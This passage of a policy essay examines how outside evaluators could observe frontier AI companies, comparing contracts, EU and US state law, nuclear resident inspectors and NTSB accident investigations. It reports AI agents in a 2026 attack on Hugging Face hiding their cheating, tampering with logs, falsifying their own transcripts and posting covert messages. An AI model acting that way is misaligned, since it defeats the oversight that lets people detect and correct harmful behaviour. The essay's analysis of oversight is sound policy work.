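The proposals differ most on when observation should happen. The access levels apply to an evaluation of one model, usually before its release. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. It asks for embedded evaluators with the same level of access as employees. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours repeating company-wide assessments like its pilot. Both approaches would cover internal deployment and require companies to tolerate outsiders for much longer.

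AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have sufficient technical access to assess the characteristic they are studying. Where relevant, they should also see the instructions that the company gives the model, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. The required access therefore depends on the question, but there is still much room for disagreement about what is "sufficient". The Forum's later letter on embedding adds candid one-on-one conversations with staff, which METR's framework also requires but the three access levels do not include.

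Transcripts from real use raise the same privacy concerns as requests for chatbot data under Article 40. METR's idea for searching training data could help. An investigator writes a question, such as whether an agent hid an error from its user, and an AI classifier applies it to each record and returns a count, so nobody has to read most of the conversations. Classifiers make mistakes, so people would still need to check a sample, preferably on the company's own machines and with names removed. Privacy is easier to handle in internal deployments, because most of the users are employees whom the company can notify in advance.

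### Secrets, redactions and publication

An evaluator with deep access could leak a model's design or a way around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues consider this unlikely but serious. They also warn that people who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries use accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a visitor opens, and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators can also limit what their own colleagues know. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), researchers working on an unreleased model refer to it only by a code name.

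"Least privilege", a common safeguard under which visitors see only what they need for their task, conflicts with the purpose of embedding. It works for an auditor with a checklist, but an observer often discovers what they need by coming across it. Meta's academics, for example, learned too late about data they could have requested. A company could instead let observers read widely but strictly limit what they copy.

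Rules that protect secrets inside the building still leave open what the observer may publish. At Anthropic, METR used its right to tell readers about important redactions, and it keeps that right in the approach it published in October 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's limits on the grounds for redaction would complement this right by reducing how much is redacted.

METR's approach has not made its agreements uniform. Six days after publishing it, METR released a review that Anthropic had the power to veto.

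In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that trusted conclusions can replace public evidence. She argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators of frontier AI lack the agreed methods that let an accountant certify a balance sheet without publishing every invoice, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

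This is a good objection to Anthropic's proposal to rely on evaluators' conclusions, particularly when those conclusions are forecasts. A sensible redaction clause would therefore make evidence for a disputed judgment harder to remove than details that only illustrate an established fact.

### Contracts and industry standards

Voluntary contracts are quick to arrange. METR and Redwood were in OpenAI's offices about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, far sooner than Congress could have passed a law. A contract can also be tailored to an unusual question, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research.

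The weakness is that the company can decline to renew. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He thinks METR might have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

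To limit conflicts of interest, METR refuses companies' money and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies or at their direction. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A strict reader could object that METR depends on Anthropic for free model use and that Accenture depends on it for payment.

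Gyges is right that these contracts don't give observers a regulator's authority, but a check can be useful without being binding. METR corrected a misleading public statement by comparing the two versions of Anthropic's risk report, and it needed no power over the company to do that.

Disputes about independence are also political. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. People who distrust the movement may discount even a careful report from them. Using evaluators with different backgrounds would help, particularly if someone other than the host chose them.

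Industry standards can save time because the two sides don't have to negotiate every clause from scratch. Charnock and colleagues expect standards and a dedicated contact person for the evaluators to reduce the burden on company staff. But the AEF-1 standard comes from evaluators, and a company that dislikes it can hire someone who doesn't follow it.

A pact among the companies would put more pressure on each of them. In September, state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). If every company admitted observers, none would bear the costs and legal risks alone. But the pact would still depend on every company keeping its word, even after an embarrassing incident.

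### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and manage their systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are ordinary state laws, and their main duties apply to large developers.

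| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use, and the Commission has had enforcement powers under the AI Act since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation | Expected, with exceptions | The company describes how it uses outside evaluators | Similar to California |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The company | The company | The company |
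| Reports of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |

The EU Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. A company can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Companies could therefore regularly cite a shortage of evaluators as an excuse. A public list of qualified evaluators and their availability would make that claim easier to check.

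The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to fill this gap. They interpret AL1 as the minimum but acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. The Code is more specific about time, setting a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations.

It also contains an unusually strong publication term. Companies must give some independent evaluators free access to study models already on the market, may not retaliate against them for publishing, and generally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. In return, evaluators must follow safety and confidentiality rules, including limits on collecting users' data. However, embedded observers, who see far more than people testing a released model, have no equivalent guarantee.

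The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do the work, and demand technical access, including to source code. These experts don't need a company's invitation, but they work for the Commission under its confidentiality rules, so their findings need not reach the public.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

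Under California's SB 53, a company that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the full version for five years. This resembles the disclosure right that METR negotiated, except that it covers the company's reports about itself. Legislators could fairly easily extend the rule to outside evaluators' reports.

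The state laws also cover some of what happens before release. Large developers in California must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. No outsider has to check the assessments, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

There is no comparable federal law. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasts this with the EU, where OpenAI has already used the incident reporting system. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Representative Lieu's office, says a bipartisan House group has proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors whom the Department of Commerce would accredit. Accreditation would let the government exclude unqualified auditors and those with conflicts of interest, but companies could still choose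 the most lenient accredited auditor, so the department would also need some say in which auditor each company gets.

### Incidents that nobody reports

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs, as Liu reports. He wrote in his prepared testimony that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents might never become public. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout development.

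Reporting laws depend on companies noticing what their agents do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in the July attack to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. It also asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

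California's 15-day reporting period begins when the company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may have less to report than a careful one. According to PulseAugur's short summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has recognised that disclosure could also give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. One remedy METR suggests is to share sensitive findings with a government body or a trusted intermediary instead of publishing everything.

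This objection deserves weight because voluntary cooperation has produced a lot of information. METR's pilot with four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of those companies might have searched less hard if every result had gone straight to the press or a plaintiff's lawyer. But a company gains somewhat less from not looking when an embedded observer is looking too.

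### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies

In his September pledge, Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined legislation that would write embedded evaluators at frontier companies into law. It would also include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block dangerous training. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

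David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a large company wants rules that suit it and burden its rivals. Hosting six evaluators might cost a company with $1 billion in revenue about as much as one with $50 billion. California limits this problem by applying the main duties in SB 53 only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal law could do the same.

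The plan would also constrain Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to hurt competitors would be odd to request a power to block training. Sacks's charge is more convincing when applied to the details. If a law required embedded evaluators but let each company choose, pay and dismiss them, a company could meet its legal duty with an observer it controlled. Legislators can accept embedded evaluators without accepting a company's version of the terms.

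### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

US nuclear regulations provide an older example of employee-like access. A plant's operator must give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. The operator must also provide free office space. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Embedded evaluators have barely begun to discuss the problem of such warnings.

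The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the plant operator, writes and releases the inspection report. The operator's managers hear the findings at a closing meeting and can contest them. An operator that wants to keep commercial information out of public files has to justify the request in a sworn statement, and the commission decides whether to grant it. The commission itself withholds details that could help someone attack a plant.

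Nuclear operators pay for most of this system through fees to the commission, so no plant hires its own inspector. A similar levy on AI companies could support evaluators without tying their income to any one host, much as the central fund did for auditors in Gujarat.

Observers who are always on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining intact. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant while the damage developed. Its inspector general later found that concern about the operator's costs had influenced a decision to let the plant keep running before an inspection.

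The comparison with AI fails in three ways. A nuclear plant needs a licence with detailed technical conditions, so an inspector can check a valve or procedure against a written requirement. As Cotra points out, nobody has comparable standards for the risk of losing control of AI. Reactors also change slowly, while an AI company can give its agents new permissions in an afternoon. Finally, a few training details could be worth a great deal to another AI company, whereas learning how a pump works does not enable a visitor to build a competing power station.

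Staffing is also a problem. The US needs over 100 resident inspectors for its nuclear plants, two for each of more than 50 sites. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website. Placing teams of six, like the one at Anthropic, in five companies would take 30 people and leave nobody at METR to investigate incidents or develop new tests. If a government required embedded evaluators immediately, many of them would probably be inexperienced. It could begin with the companies whose models pose the greatest risk and expand the requirement as more people gained experience.

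### The party system for accident investigations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the US. It has only a few hundred employees, so it relies on the companies involved for technical knowledge. Under its *party system*, it can invite an airline, an aircraft manufacturer or a pilots' union to contribute specialists, who work under the board's direction. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party in the investigation.

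This reverses the arrangement at OpenAI, where the company invited the investigators and decided what they could see. The NTSB leads the investigation, can subpoena records and witnesses, and can remove a party that breaks its rules. In 2024 Boeing gave reporters unreleased details about the investigation of a door panel that blew off one of its aircraft in flight. The board stopped sharing its investigative information with Boeing and said it would subpoena the company for any records it needed.

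Parties help establish the facts and can check factual material for errors. They take no part in the board's final analysis, but they can submit their own proposed findings, which the board puts in the public file. A company can therefore put its view on the public record but can't block the board's conclusions.

The law also lets the NTSB publish trade secrets when public health or safety requires it, after notifying the company and hearing its objections if there is time. Cockpit voice recordings get stronger protection. The board may not release the audio, but it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. Investigators of AI incidents could treat users' conversations similarly, quoting only what is needed to explain an agent's actions and keeping the full record private.

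Aviation law also partly addresses companies' fear of disclosure. Nobody may use the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still sue and use other evidence, including much of the factual material investigators collect. A similar rule for AI would keep companies liable for harm while making it less risky for their engineers to speak openly to investigators. Incident reporting would still need to be mandatory, because protection alone would not persuade every company to come forward.

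The party system has a built-in conflict of interest, since a manufacturer's engineers help investigate a crash for which the manufacturer may have to pay. Parties with opposing interests can correct one another to some extent, as when an airline wants to blame the engine and the engine's maker wants to blame the airline's maintenance. In an AI incident, however, one company may hold nearly all the evidence. Hugging Face could have served as a second party in July because it had its own records of the attack, but an incident that never left OpenAI's systems would have had no such party.

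AI agents' records are less dependable than an aircraft's flight recorder because agents can alter them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. According to its *Updates*, METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems. Even an investigator with subpoena power would learn little from altered logs, so a law on AI investigations would need to require tamper-resistant records before any incident occurs.

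An accident board also requires less prior agreement than an inspectorate. The NTSB determines what happened and makes recommendations, but it sets no safety standards and cannot ground an aircraft. The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department. Congress could create a similar body for AI before anyone agrees how to measure whether a model is safe. In the meantime, planned observation could continue under contracts, with a short law setting minimum requirements for the terms a host has most reason to weaken: who chooses the observer, who rules on disputed redactions, and whether the public learns that a visit ended early.
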